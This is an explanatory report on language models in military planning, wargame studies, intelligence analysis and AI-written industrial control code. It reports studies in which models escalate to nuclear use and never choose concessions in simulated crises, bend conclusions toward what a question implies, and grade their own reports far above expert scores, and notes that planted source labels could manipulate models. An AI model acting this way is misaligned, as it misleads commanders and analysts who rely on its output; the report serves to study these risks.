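Officials and reporters use "AI" for military software that works in very different ways. Image recognition finds vehicles and buildings in drone video. An office chatbot drafts emails and summarises documents. A planning aid proposes or tests courses of action, and may use a language model for only part of that work.

Thunderforge is the clearest example of a military planning tool that uses language models. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, announced it in March 2025. According to DefenseScoop (2025), Scale AI leads the work, Anduril contributes its Lattice software, and Microsoft provides the language models. The first users are the American military headquarters for the Pacific and for Europe. Defense One (2025) reported that the Defense Innovation Unit wanted Thunderforge to help with campaign development,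 strategic assessment and allocating resources across a theatre.

It's hard to tell how far along the project is. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) described it as a prototype. In January 2026, Tadross and Jonker still used the future tense for its most ambitious part, agents that would run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight to test a plan. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news aggregator's summary of a Breaking Defense item about a Scale AI e-book, reported that both headquarters were using agents by October. It said the agents could build a simulation scenario in hours, compared with weeks for specialist programmers.

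The main claim about Thunderforge's results comes from the same summary, which says an unnamed "leading defense research organization" found that planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. An advertisement for what appears to be the same e-book, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, instead describes the 36% as a cut in "strategic and operational planning time". Mission analysis is one step of planning, so the advertisement claims much more than the test measured. Without the tester's name, the number of teams or the grading method, even the smaller claim remains unconfirmed.

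Maven Smart System is bigger and older, and most of its best-known features don't use language models. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is the fullest public description and draws partly on unpublished documents from Palantir, the main contractor. Maven puts data from many sensors and databases on one map. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets, and a recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or guns that could strike them. The number of users passed 20,000 in May 2025, and CSIS estimates it has since reached about 80,000.

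Language models came later, through a Palantir layer called AIP. Users can ask questions about documents they have uploaded, set up assistants with access to tools, and build functions that run on a language model. A former technology chief for Maven said that the models can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. An anonymous official credited them with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition, but CSIS gives no measurements to support either figure. Maven's best-known result predates most of these uses of language models. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The result shows how much putting all the data on one screen can help, but little about the effect of language models.

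In June 2026, the Pentagon went further with Agent Network, whose agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department says the system does not select or strike targets autonomously. Tucker (2026) reported in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* that concerns about the power and governance of such agents persist. In the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, leaders describe their goal as human decisions at machine speed, but it isn't obvious what the human contributes at that speed.

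GenAI.mil is an office chatbot. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 for more than 3 million soldiers, civilians and contractors, first with Google's Gemini and later with versions of Grok and ChatGPT, according to Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, an essay hostile to the whole project. The chatbot can become a planning aid whenever an officer pastes an order into it. The Pentagon may have anticipated this. Raw Story's *Explosive leak reveals shocking new use of AI in Trump's Pentagon* cites a single anonymous source, who describes a list of dos and don'ts that told staff not to use the tool for targeting or threat evaluation without human validation.

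Other NATO members also use Maven, according to CSIS, and British and Canadian personnel have helped the US Air Force test planning software. Some advocates want the tools to replace part of the staff. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* calls for smaller, AI-enabled command structures, partly because China plans to attack large, centralised ones. A smaller staff would also have fewer people who could catch errors such as a reference to a 3rd Engineer Company that does not exist.

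### What AI did in Iran and Venezuela

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that US Central Command has said it uses a range of AI tools to manage data for these operations. CSIS goes further and states as fact that Maven helped to strike the 1,000 targets.

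The language model's role is less certain. CSIS cites press reports, not officials, for the claims that the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude through Maven in Iran and that forces used Claude through an unspecified Palantir system in the capture of Nicolás Maduro, the former president of Venezuela. The reports are plausible because Claude was the model behind Maven's language features until a contract dispute put its future there in doubt. But "used Claude" could mean that Claude drafted a strike plan or that it looked up the rules on sharing documents with allies, and Maven has features for both. These accounts don't show that a language model proposed a target or wrote a plan that anyone carried out.

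Commentators have often overlooked this distinction. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that misunderstandings about AI in the Iran strikes have distracted people from the deeper question of how much deliberation armed forces are giving up for speed.

### The DASH experiments

The most detailed public evidence on the quality of machine-made plans comes from the US Air Force. In 2025, it held three experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams watched military crews at work, built tools for them in about two weeks, and compared results with and without the tools.

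The second experiment, DASH 2, focused on choosing the best available weapon for a known target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reported that the software was about as accurate as the human crews, and that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that share to over 90%.

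Major General Robert Claude was less enthusiastic. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", and gave the example of software that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. Both accounts may be right, because crews also come up with bad plans. But the department didn't publish the crews' score, so "on par with humans" could mean that the crews and the software both did well or both did badly.

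The published speeds also differ widely. According to General Claude, the machine took about 8 seconds and the crew about 16 minutes, which makes the machine 120 times as fast. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, gives 16 times, and Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* gives roughly 400. The 400 probably compares time per plan, since the machine produced ten plans in its 8 seconds (0.8 seconds each) and the crew produced three in its 16 minutes (320 seconds each). The figure of 16 is harder to reconcile with the general's numbers.

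None of these speeds includes the time a person needs to check the plans. The 6,000 solutions come to about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of every 300 would be invalid, and an officer who spent one minute checking each of the 300 would need five hours to find them all.

Supporters now quote a figure from DASH 3, held in September 2025. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account, Colonel John Ohlund said the best tool's courses of action were 97% viable and tactically valid. Humans took about 19 minutes and scored 48%. Ohlund also said his team observed no hallucinations.

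The details make the comparison much less impressive. The 97% is the best tool's score, and the official account gives no scores for the others. Ohlund himself listed several other problems in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and the company behind the winning tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the narrative parts for its software. A staff in a real crisis wouldn't have a development team to tidy up the incoming reports. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating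 courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

The most telling gap is weather, which General Claude gave as his example of what went wrong in DASH 2. The simulation still couldn't fully represent it in DASH 3. Henley reports that human organisers added it by hand as events such as a closed airfield. So the 97% isn't evidence that the tools had learned to check for cloud.

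It also isn't clear that DASH tested language models. The Air Force hasn't identified the companies, and the public accounts don't include the type of AI each tool used. Ohlund mentioned hallucinations as a risk "particularly when utilizing LLMs", so some of the tools may have used LLMs. But a program that ranks thousands of weapon and target pairs in an hour could easily be a conventional optimiser. DASH is fairly good evidence that software can produce battle plans quickly, but it provides little evidence that language models can produce good ones.

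The people who used the tools still wanted them. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist who works on the experiments, told the Dayton Daily News that the tools weren't perfect but that crews would love to have them tomorrow (*Air Force advances AI tools*). The Air Force held a follow-up in June 2026 that brought together tools from the earlier events (Edwards, 2026, *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*). In ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, an officer explains that the Air Force has set up DASH so that tools that pass can move to the classified networks where crews will use them in real operations.

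### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also studied what language models do when they make the decisions themselves. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave models and national security experts a scenario about a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on the scenario's wording. Both studies used models that are now several generations old. Payne (2026) summarises the two studies in *AI Arms and Influence* and criticises this kind of study for relying on single decisions or very simple games, where reputation can't build up.

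Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, then announced an intention and chose an action at the same time as its opponent. The action didn't have to match the announced intention.

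The models chose from 30 actions. Payne gave each action a hidden value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for an all-out attack on cities. A return to the starting positions was worth 0, and a limited nuclear strike was worth 450. The side whose action had the higher value gained territory, and a big enough lead ended the game. At nuclear levels, the software had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing a model's action with one that was one to three steps more extreme, and only that model knew the change was an accident.

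| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear strike, or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Won, games without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Won, games with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents escalated its lesser nuclear actions to the maximum. Opponents reduced their level of force after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

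No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest choice in the tournament was a return to the starting positions, which models picked 45 times. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming".

GPT-5.2's behavior varied the most between games. Without a deadline, it was so restrained that the other models took its territory, and it used nuclear weapons in one of six appearances. With a deadline, it used them in all eight. If deadlines made no difference, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time.

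### From the game to the staff room

The game's design partly explains some of these results. A player gains territory by choosing a more extreme action than its opponent, so a model that makes a concession usually loses territory. The rules also make threats of strategic attack much weaker until someone has used a nuclear weapon, which rewards the side that uses one first. When the software works out a turn, it counts territory and damage to forces but not civilian deaths.

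The prompts also encourage nuclear use. In one scenario, the model reads that hesitation means total annihilation and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, it reads that all options must be considered, despite the nuclear taboo, because the alternative is national annihilation. A model that then uses nuclear weapons is following its instructions fairly closely. Payne's finding that the taboo was "no impediment" would be much stronger if it came from neutral prompts.

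Payne also attributes personalities to the models, such as "a calculating hawk" for Claude and "the madman" for Gemini. But the prompts had already described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk, so when Gemini writes about its "intuitive and dramatic style", it is repeating its prompt. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and behaved in its own consistent way in either role. That is a fair answer to the claim that the roles explain everything, but 21 games are too few to separate the model's effect from the role's with much confidence.

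Payne acknowledges a similar problem with the deadlines. They came with particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the story. The competition for mineral deposits helps a little, because its prompt sets a 15-turn limit and winner-takes-all terms but doesn't mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 still used tactical nuclear weapons in both of its games there.

The study's biggest gap is that it had no human players. Nobody knows how often officers or diplomats would use nuclear weapons under Payne's rules, and they might do so quite often in a game where nothing is at stake. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with people and found the people less aggressive, but they used older models and a different game.

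In a staff room, a language model writes for a planner, who can ignore it, and a commander decides what to do. In Payne's game, each model had to pick an action itself every turn and couldn't ask for better intelligence or consult an ally. The game's rates of nuclear use therefore don't predict what would happen if a headquarters installed a planning assistant.

The effect of wording seems much more likely to carry over to real planning. Real orders are full of deadlines and warnings about what failure would mean. If a deadline in the prompt can make a restrained model aggressive, two planners who describe the same situation differently may get different courses of action from the same model, and neither will see the other's.

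The game is also relevant to wargaming, where staffs may want a model to play the enemy. In one of Payne's scenarios, a test of an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to a strategic nuclear threat within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. A headquarters that switched suppliers could therefore get a very different forecast of the same crisis. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were also bad at representing differences between opponents, so telling a model which general to play may not help much.

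The models' predictions failed at critical moments. In a game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was well ahead on turn 11. It noted that GPT-5.2 might act out of desperation, but still predicted only a demonstration of a nuclear weapon. GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won. A planner who relied on Claude's forecast would have underestimated the threat, even though the assessment mentioned the danger.

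### Who decides on nuclear use

Payne writes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and several governments have publicly ruled it out. In a 2022 joint paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both statements are political commitments, and neither provides for inspections.

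The 2022 promise is broader than the American and Chinese statement because it includes the word "informing". The American and Chinese statement covers only the decision itself, so a model could summarise the warnings, estimate the enemy's intentions and draft the options without breaking it. The 2022 promise requires human control of those steps too, but the three governments didn't define control. An officer who asks a model for three options and forwards them might count as exercising it.

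The models in Payne's tournament never used any of the eight concessions available to them. If a model drafted a list of options for a president and left out concessions, the president would still have full control over the decision but might not see a way to back down.

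## Language models in intelligence analysis

Every military plan depends on an estimate of what the enemy has and what it intends to do. Intelligence analysts make that estimate from reports that may be second-hand, out of date or deliberately false, and they may not learn for years whether they were right. A language model can help them review far more material. But an analyst judges a report largely by the details around its main claim, such as who saw what and how sure they were, and a summary can easily omit them.

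### From a report to a judgement

Suppose a government wants to know whether its neighbour has moved air-defence missiles to a port. A dock worker tells an intelligence officer that crates arrived at pier 4 on Tuesday and may have held missiles. He didn't see the crates but heard about them from his cousin, and he says a crane driver thought they held pumps. The officer writes this up and notes that the dock worker has been wrong before.

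An analyst starts by searching for everything on missiles at the port. The search program finds the officer's report but misses a later message, which mentions neither missiles nor the port. In that message, the officer warns that the same source, whom he refers to only by number, once invented a story for money.

The report may also need translating. If the dock worker speaks Turkish, his verb ending shows that he is repeating hearsay. He would say *gelmiş* (the crates came, as far as he has heard) rather than *geldi* (the crates came). If a model translates both as "arrived", his hearsay reads as an eyewitness account.

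Triage determines which reports an analyst reads first, or at all. A model told to look for military activity will rank a report of missiles near the top and a customs form listing pumps near the bottom. The analyst never opens the form, so she doesn't know it contains evidence against the missile report.

The model then summarizes the report as "Source reports possible missiles at pier 4." The summary keeps one caveat, "possible", but omits the cousin, the crane driver and the source's record. If another model condenses the summary for a daily digest, it may drop "possible" too.

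During the assessment, the analyst weighs all the evidence she has and decides what it means. If she asks a model what the missile delivery reveals about the neighbour's intentions, its answer may well treat the delivery as a fact.

Finally, she has to state how sure she is. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces the official wording for American estimates, which separates likelihood, or how probable the event is, from confidence, or how good the evidence is. High confidence generally means high-quality information from multiple sources. The analyst could therefore call the delivery likely but give the judgement low confidence. If a model shortens this to "probably", readers lose the warning that the evidence all comes from one man's cousin.

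The words for likelihood also have agreed meanings. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, found that readers understood terms like "probable" differently, so he proposed fixed ranges for them. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) reproduces these ranges, in which "probable" means about 75% and "almost certain" about 93%. British analysts use a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick. A model that replaces "probable" with "almost certain" to improve the style can change the estimate by about 18 percentage points.

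### Three summaries of one source

Suppose the officer's agency shares the report with an ally, which issues its own version and credits "a source with access to the port". The dock worker also talks to a local journalist, who publishes a story about military cargo. The analyst's model summarises all three accounts. One summary reports missiles at pier 4, another air-defence equipment at the port, and the third a military delivery on Tuesday.

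The analyst asks the model whether other reporting supports the missile claim, and its answer is that three sources agree. All three got the claim from the dock worker. This is circular reporting, which also misleads human analysts.

The effect on the estimate can be large. Suppose she thought the missiles were 50% likely before she read anything, and sources like this one are right 65% of the time. One report takes her to 65%. If three independent sources had made the same claim, the odds would be

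$$\frac{P(\text{missiles})}{P(\text{no missiles})} = \left(\frac{0.65}{0.35}\right)^3 \approx 6.4$$

which is a probability of about 86%. On the Probability Yardstick, she has gone from "likely" to "highly likely". She can also now claim multiple sources, so her confidence rises as well. She has learned nothing new about the port.

In practice, reports are often only partly dependent. The ally, for example, might have sent someone to look at the pier. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates what three agreeing reports from one source are worth when each is 65% reliable. They count as three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, and as one if they are exact copies. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they count as 1.7 reports, which would raise the analyst's confidence to about 74%.

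### How models treat repeated reports

The closest test of the port problem uses news reports. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models on false claims about invented people, backed by reports from invented outlets. The models were asked whether each claim was true. Some prompts included a note that all the reports came from one story. The table gives the share of the 80 false claims that each model accepted.

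| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three rewordings | Three copies, with note | Three rewordings, with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% | 57% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% | 36% |

The two small models at the top treated copies as confirmation, and the note made little difference to their answers. Identical copies had much less effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it accepted the claim every time it was given three rewordings. This is a problem for intelligence work, because a model that summarises three copies of a report turns them into three rewordings. Rewording also hides the copying from ordinary software. The researchers' text-matching program linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but it linked none of the rewrites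 when three models each reworded 200 articles.

The note didn't make Gemini 2.5 Pro a good judge either. With three copies and the note, it called 90% of the claims false, although a single uncorroborated report doesn't show that a claim is false. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the note would have made Gemini reject true claims too.

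These were news claims given without background, and all four models are now well behind the best. Shao and colleagues tested newer models on artificial problems in which the prompt stated how reliable the reports were and how closely they were related. When the errors in one source's reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right answers. The researchers then told them to count each source only once, a common remedy for double counting. Both models followed the instruction, which made them discard real evidence, and their answers were then typically off by about 21 percentage points. The same instruction improved the answers of the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 when the reports were exact copies, but worsened them when the reports were independent.

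So the best current models can apparently do the arithmetic, at least in that case, if they have information about how the reports are related. The model in the port example lacked it because the ally and the journalist had both left out their sources. A wrong source label can also do harm. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives a message, even when nothing shows that the claim is genuine. Someone who plants documents could exploit this.

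### What summaries leave out

Few public tests cover intelligence products. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of work with publicly available material, requires a verified product to have a traceable source for every claim, calibrated confidence, disagreements between sources shown to the reader, and a check by an analyst. None of the papers it covers demonstrates a language model system that fully meets this standard. In one of them, models wrote structured drafts for triage and search, but none produced reports that analysts would accept on who was behind a complex cyber-attack.

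Humanitarian agencies publish situation reports that resemble intelligence summaries. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared 121 of them with 261 reports that DeepSeek models wrote from social media posts about the same five disasters. Other models graded every report on 15 kinds of information, such as casualties and road access. For Cyclone Idai, which hit Mozambique in 2019, one grader gave the best machine-written reports 0.827 and the professional ones 0.821, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other graders scored the professional reports higher.

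The models' reports had something under nearly every heading, but in the three main disasters they contained only 5 to 11% of the figures that officials published the same day. Between 85 and 90% of the numbers in the reports matched a number in the posts, so the models hadn't made up most of them, but the posts lacked most of the official figures. An analyst who checked each number against its source would have found few errors and still had a poor picture of the disaster.

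The machine reports also scored worse on stating their date, issuing organisation and authority, in all 12 combinations of disaster and grader. An analyst needs those details to tell whether two reports have the same origin.

Summaries can also lose caveats. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined summaries of Japanese medical videos and found that summarising tended to remove conversational hedges, the Japanese equivalents of "I think" and "maybe". Formal expressions of uncertainty survived better. A report that quotes an informant contains many conversational hedges, so it may lose more than a carefully written estimate would, although nobody seems to have tested this on intelligence reports.

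Using one model to check another model's summary is risky. In *Towards Automated Situation Awareness* (2025), two human experts gave peacebuilding reports written by a GPT model 62% of the available points for relevance and completeness, while the GPT model gave its own reports 100%.

### Confidence that means something

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 of every 100 claims it makes with 80% confidence should be true. Most evidence on calibration comes from general questions. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises several studies. Ulmer and colleagues (2025) found that models rarely hedge because they are biased towards sounding helpful and decisive. In an older study, Harsha and colleagues (2023) asked models to rate their confidence in their explanations. The ratings averaged 94% however good or bad the explanation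 was, so an analyst couldn't use ratings like these to find which of her judgements are weak.

Jackson and colleagues (2025) found that models were less likely to explain a probability when the scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. If this holds in intelligence work, models would be less likely to explain a warning of war than a routine forecast.

The wording of a request can sway a model's conclusion, as it did in the simulated nuclear crises. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested fourteen leading models on data analysis and found that those most likely to be right under neutral conditions were often the easiest to push towards a different conclusion. An agency that picks its model by benchmark scores could therefore end up with one that gives a minister's office the answer its question implies. The test used research data rather than intelligence, but intelligence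 analysts have long faced this kind of pressure.

### The Turing Institute's study for GCHQ

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers, commissioned an early study of many of these questions from the Alan Turing Institute. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mostly analysts and officials, and an exercise with 16 senior officials.

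The researchers concluded that analysts should use AI. British standards require an assessment to be comprehensive, and an analyst who ignores a tool that could find more of the evidence may be breaking that rule. But the researchers found that AI adds to the uncertainty already present in intelligence, especially when one model's output becomes another's input. In the UK government's news release about the study (*Alan Turing Institute*, 2024), co-author Alexander Babuta called AI "a critical tool" for analysts and said that they must communicate the new uncertainty to the people who make high-stakes decisions.

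Hughes and colleagues want analysts to explain AI's contribution to decision-makers in layers. Technical measures of a model's performance would be reduced to two, its accuracy and its past consistency, and then to a single rating that informs the usual language of likelihood and confidence. Officials could ask for more detail. The analyst would remain responsible for the judgement. Most participants in the study thought that decision-makers would usually need to know only that AI had contributed.

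This suits a program that does one job repeatedly, such as sorting images, because someone can measure its error rate. A language model that both summarises cables and assesses coups has no single error rate. The exercise had the same limitation because it used made-up results from an imaginary classification system, in a story about election security. It therefore shows how officials react to AI in general, but not whether they would notice a missing caveat in a fluent summary.

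The study also gives checking one source against another as an example of a use so peripheral that mentioning it might just overload decision-makers. The later results on copied reports suggest that this use is important enough to mention. If a model's output wrongly indicates that two reports confirm each other, an analyst who relies on it will think her evidence is independently corroborated when it isn't.

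The officials examined the AI results much more closely than they would other intelligence and wanted confirmation from sources they could interpret. One participant "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". Hughes and colleagues expect officials to demand less assurance as they get used to AI. That would be justified if the systems had proved reliable, but people can get used to a tool without learning how often it is wrong.

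In an earlier Turing study, Janjeva and colleagues (2023) recommended the simpler step of displaying explicit warnings about accuracy in national security tools. But if the same warning appears on every answer, it won't show an analyst which sentence has lost its caveat.

### Models on classified networks

In May 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft was offering GPT-4 for top-secret networks, though the product still needed accreditation. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US military, now runs a chatbot called ChatDIA on JWICS, the top-secret network that American intelligence agencies share. According to Breaking Defense's *DIA centralizes AI efforts with Digital Modernization Accelerator*, it was the first chatbot of its kind there. The agency introduced it on a small scale in autumn 2025 and expanded it in December.

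The DIA is moving "very rapidly" towards using agents on classified systems, according to its chief AI officer, Major General Robert Kinney. ExecutiveGov's *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption* reported that by August 2026 the agency was updating ChatDIA to work with agents and planned to connect the agents to older data before giving them specific missions. Kinney said that how agents should interact is a "tradecraft" question that needs more work. The question is serious because agents that pass summaries to each other can repeat the port mistake without anyone seeing the original report. According to War Room (2026), the DIA has also made basic AI training mandatory, which is close to what the Turing study recommended for British analysts.

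The CIA built Osiris, which summarises publicly available material and answers questions about it. All 18 US intelligence agencies use Osiris, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC*. The CIA also plans AI "coworkers" that will help with drafting and editing, though its deputy director, Michael Ellis, says they won't "do the thinking for our analyst". But omissions in a draft can still influence an analyst's conclusions. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* that the National Security Agency's cybersecurity chief expects AI to make tasks that take days or weeks "much faster".

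The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* reports that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. The passage is about imagery, so these products may not come from language models. The article also lists open questions, including how analysts should source AI-assisted work and how much confidence they should attach to it. The Turing study raised largely the same questions two years earlier.

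The Pentagon's GenAI.mil is for unclassified work, and Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) reports that the department is developing its classified tools separately. GenAI.mil's huge number of users is therefore little evidence of how well models handle classified reports.

### Testing in secret

Most of the evidence above comes from news stories, disasters and medical videos because researchers can publish those. University researchers can't download a thousand agent reports and count the lost caveats. Even a researcher with a security clearance may not be able to publish the test questions, and without them nobody else can repeat the test. Scoring an assessment of the port also requires knowing what was in the crates, which may be secret or unknown.

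Details of failures are even harder to share. Describing how a model misread the dock worker's report would reveal that the agency had a source at the port and what it wanted to know. Agencies also restrict sensitive reports to small groups, so a team that catches an error may be unable to warn colleagues who use the same model, let alone the company that made it.

Agencies may well run good tests of their own. Hughes and colleagues had access to officials across the British system, but couldn't discuss in an unclassified study how far the use of AI had progressed. They reported that the UK government had no agreed minimum technical standards for such systems, and recommended a formal accreditation scheme. Breaking Defense's account of ChatDIA gives the size of the team behind the reforms and the 40 days it took to award one contract, but not how often the chatbot makes mistakes.

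## Models that arrive through suppliers and contractors

The Defense Intelligence Agency knows that it runs a chatbot, but a water company may not know that a contractor used a language model to help write the program in its pump controllers, if the contractor handed over only the program. Janjeva and colleagues warned in 2023 that the effects of such work would be "difficult to retrace", but they gave the problem one sentence and no example. Makers of industrial controllers have since published a fair amount about their own AI tools, which makes it possible to trace how a model's mistake could reach a plant that never bought a model.

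### An update with a new button

Suppose a gas company has used the same alarm software for ten years. The supplier releases version 8.2, which closes two security holes and adds a button that uses a language model to summarise the last hour's alarms. The company's engineers tested version 8.1 thoroughly, but they install 8.2 in a hurry to close the holes. An operator coming on shift finds the button handy, so the control room now relies on a language model that nobody at the company decided to adopt.

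CISA and its partners advise operators to treat an AI system like any other new OT system, which means testing its effect on safety and approving any new connection it makes. The gas company can only do that if it knows what the update contains. The agencies warn that if a supplier discloses too little, the operator may not know about functions that connect to the outside or change the normal engineering workflow. They also expect "intelligent devices" with AI for engineering and modifying control, which could do much more harm than a summary button. Refusing the update is a poor defence, since the company would also miss the security fixes.

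### How a model writes a controller's program

A PLC runs its whole program once per scan, typically every 100 to 1,000 milliseconds, and then updates its outputs. It keeps some values between scans, such as how long a pump has been running, so the same inputs can produce different outputs depending on what happened earlier.

On a large project, an engineering contractor first writes a control narrative, which describes in ordinary prose how the plant should behave. It might state that acid may flow into a reactor only while the tank is between 20% and 90% full. Control engineers then turn the narrative into a program. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the automation company ABB, reports that these narratives run from 5 to more than 500 pages and are sometimes inexact, inconsistent and incomplete. The work for a mid-sized plant can take ten engineers more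 than a year, so automation companies have a strong reason to give it to a model.

The model receives part of the narrative and a list of the plant's signals, and writes the program, often in Structured Text, a standard language for controllers. Engineers can then check the program in several ways. One is to compile it, which translates it into a form the controller can run. The compiler rejects misspelt names and mismatched data types, but it would accept a program that opens the acid valve when the tank is full, because that program is valid Structured Text.

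A formal checker can catch that error. Someone writes down a property, such as "the acid valve is never open above 90%", and the checker searches a mathematical model of the program for any sequence of inputs that violates the property. It checks only the properties someone wrote down, and it can't always reach a verdict. In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried a checker on 32 programs that contained a common type of timer, and it couldn't reach a verdict on any of the programs' 174 properties. Engineers can also run the program with chosen inputs and look at the outputs, which works with timers but covers only the situations they thought to try.

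Two systems from 2024 set the pattern for combining these checks with a model. LLM4PLC sent errors from a compiler and a formal checker back to the model so it could try again. This raised the share of programs that passed from 47% to 72%, according to the survey *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). Agents4PLC divided planning, coding and checking among several agents. Its developers also published 117 test tasks, which other researchers adopted.

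PLC engineers who audited those tasks for Tu and colleagues found defects in the answer checks of 43, and the team eventually revised 53. Scores from before the revision are therefore hard to interpret. On the revised tasks, with seven newer models, LLM4PLC produced a program that met at least 80% of the required properties in 30% of cases on average, and Agents4PLC did so in 64%. Tu and colleagues were comparing both with their own system, which reached 73%.

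### How often the programs work

*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written programs with hidden reference programs after every scan, using 301 tasks. Across eight models and four ways of using them, 84% of the programs compiled but only 72% behaved correctly. GPT-5.5 did better when working directly from the specification: 97% of its programs compiled and 84% behaved correctly. Most tasks were small, with a median of 29 lines of code. When the reference program had more than 80 lines, the models' success rate fell to 49%.

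A program written by GPT-4o shows how such an error can go unnoticed. The task was to shift values along a row of four outputs, one place at a time. All four outputs were on when an "off" came in at the first place, so only the first should have switched off. But the program overwrote the first output before passing on its old value, which switched off all four. If each output had been running a pump, all four pumps would have received a command to stop instead of one. A reset corrected the outputs two scans later, so a tester who looked only at the end of the run would have seen nothing wrong.

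Chen and colleagues examined 157 programs that ran but misbehaved. Checking only the final scan would have missed 98 of them, and checking every fifth scan would have missed 34.

They also had each model write five programs and a set of tests, then chose the program that did best on the tests. This raised the average success rate from 75% to 83%. They acknowledge that because the same model wrote the programs and the tests, it can misread the specification the same way in both.

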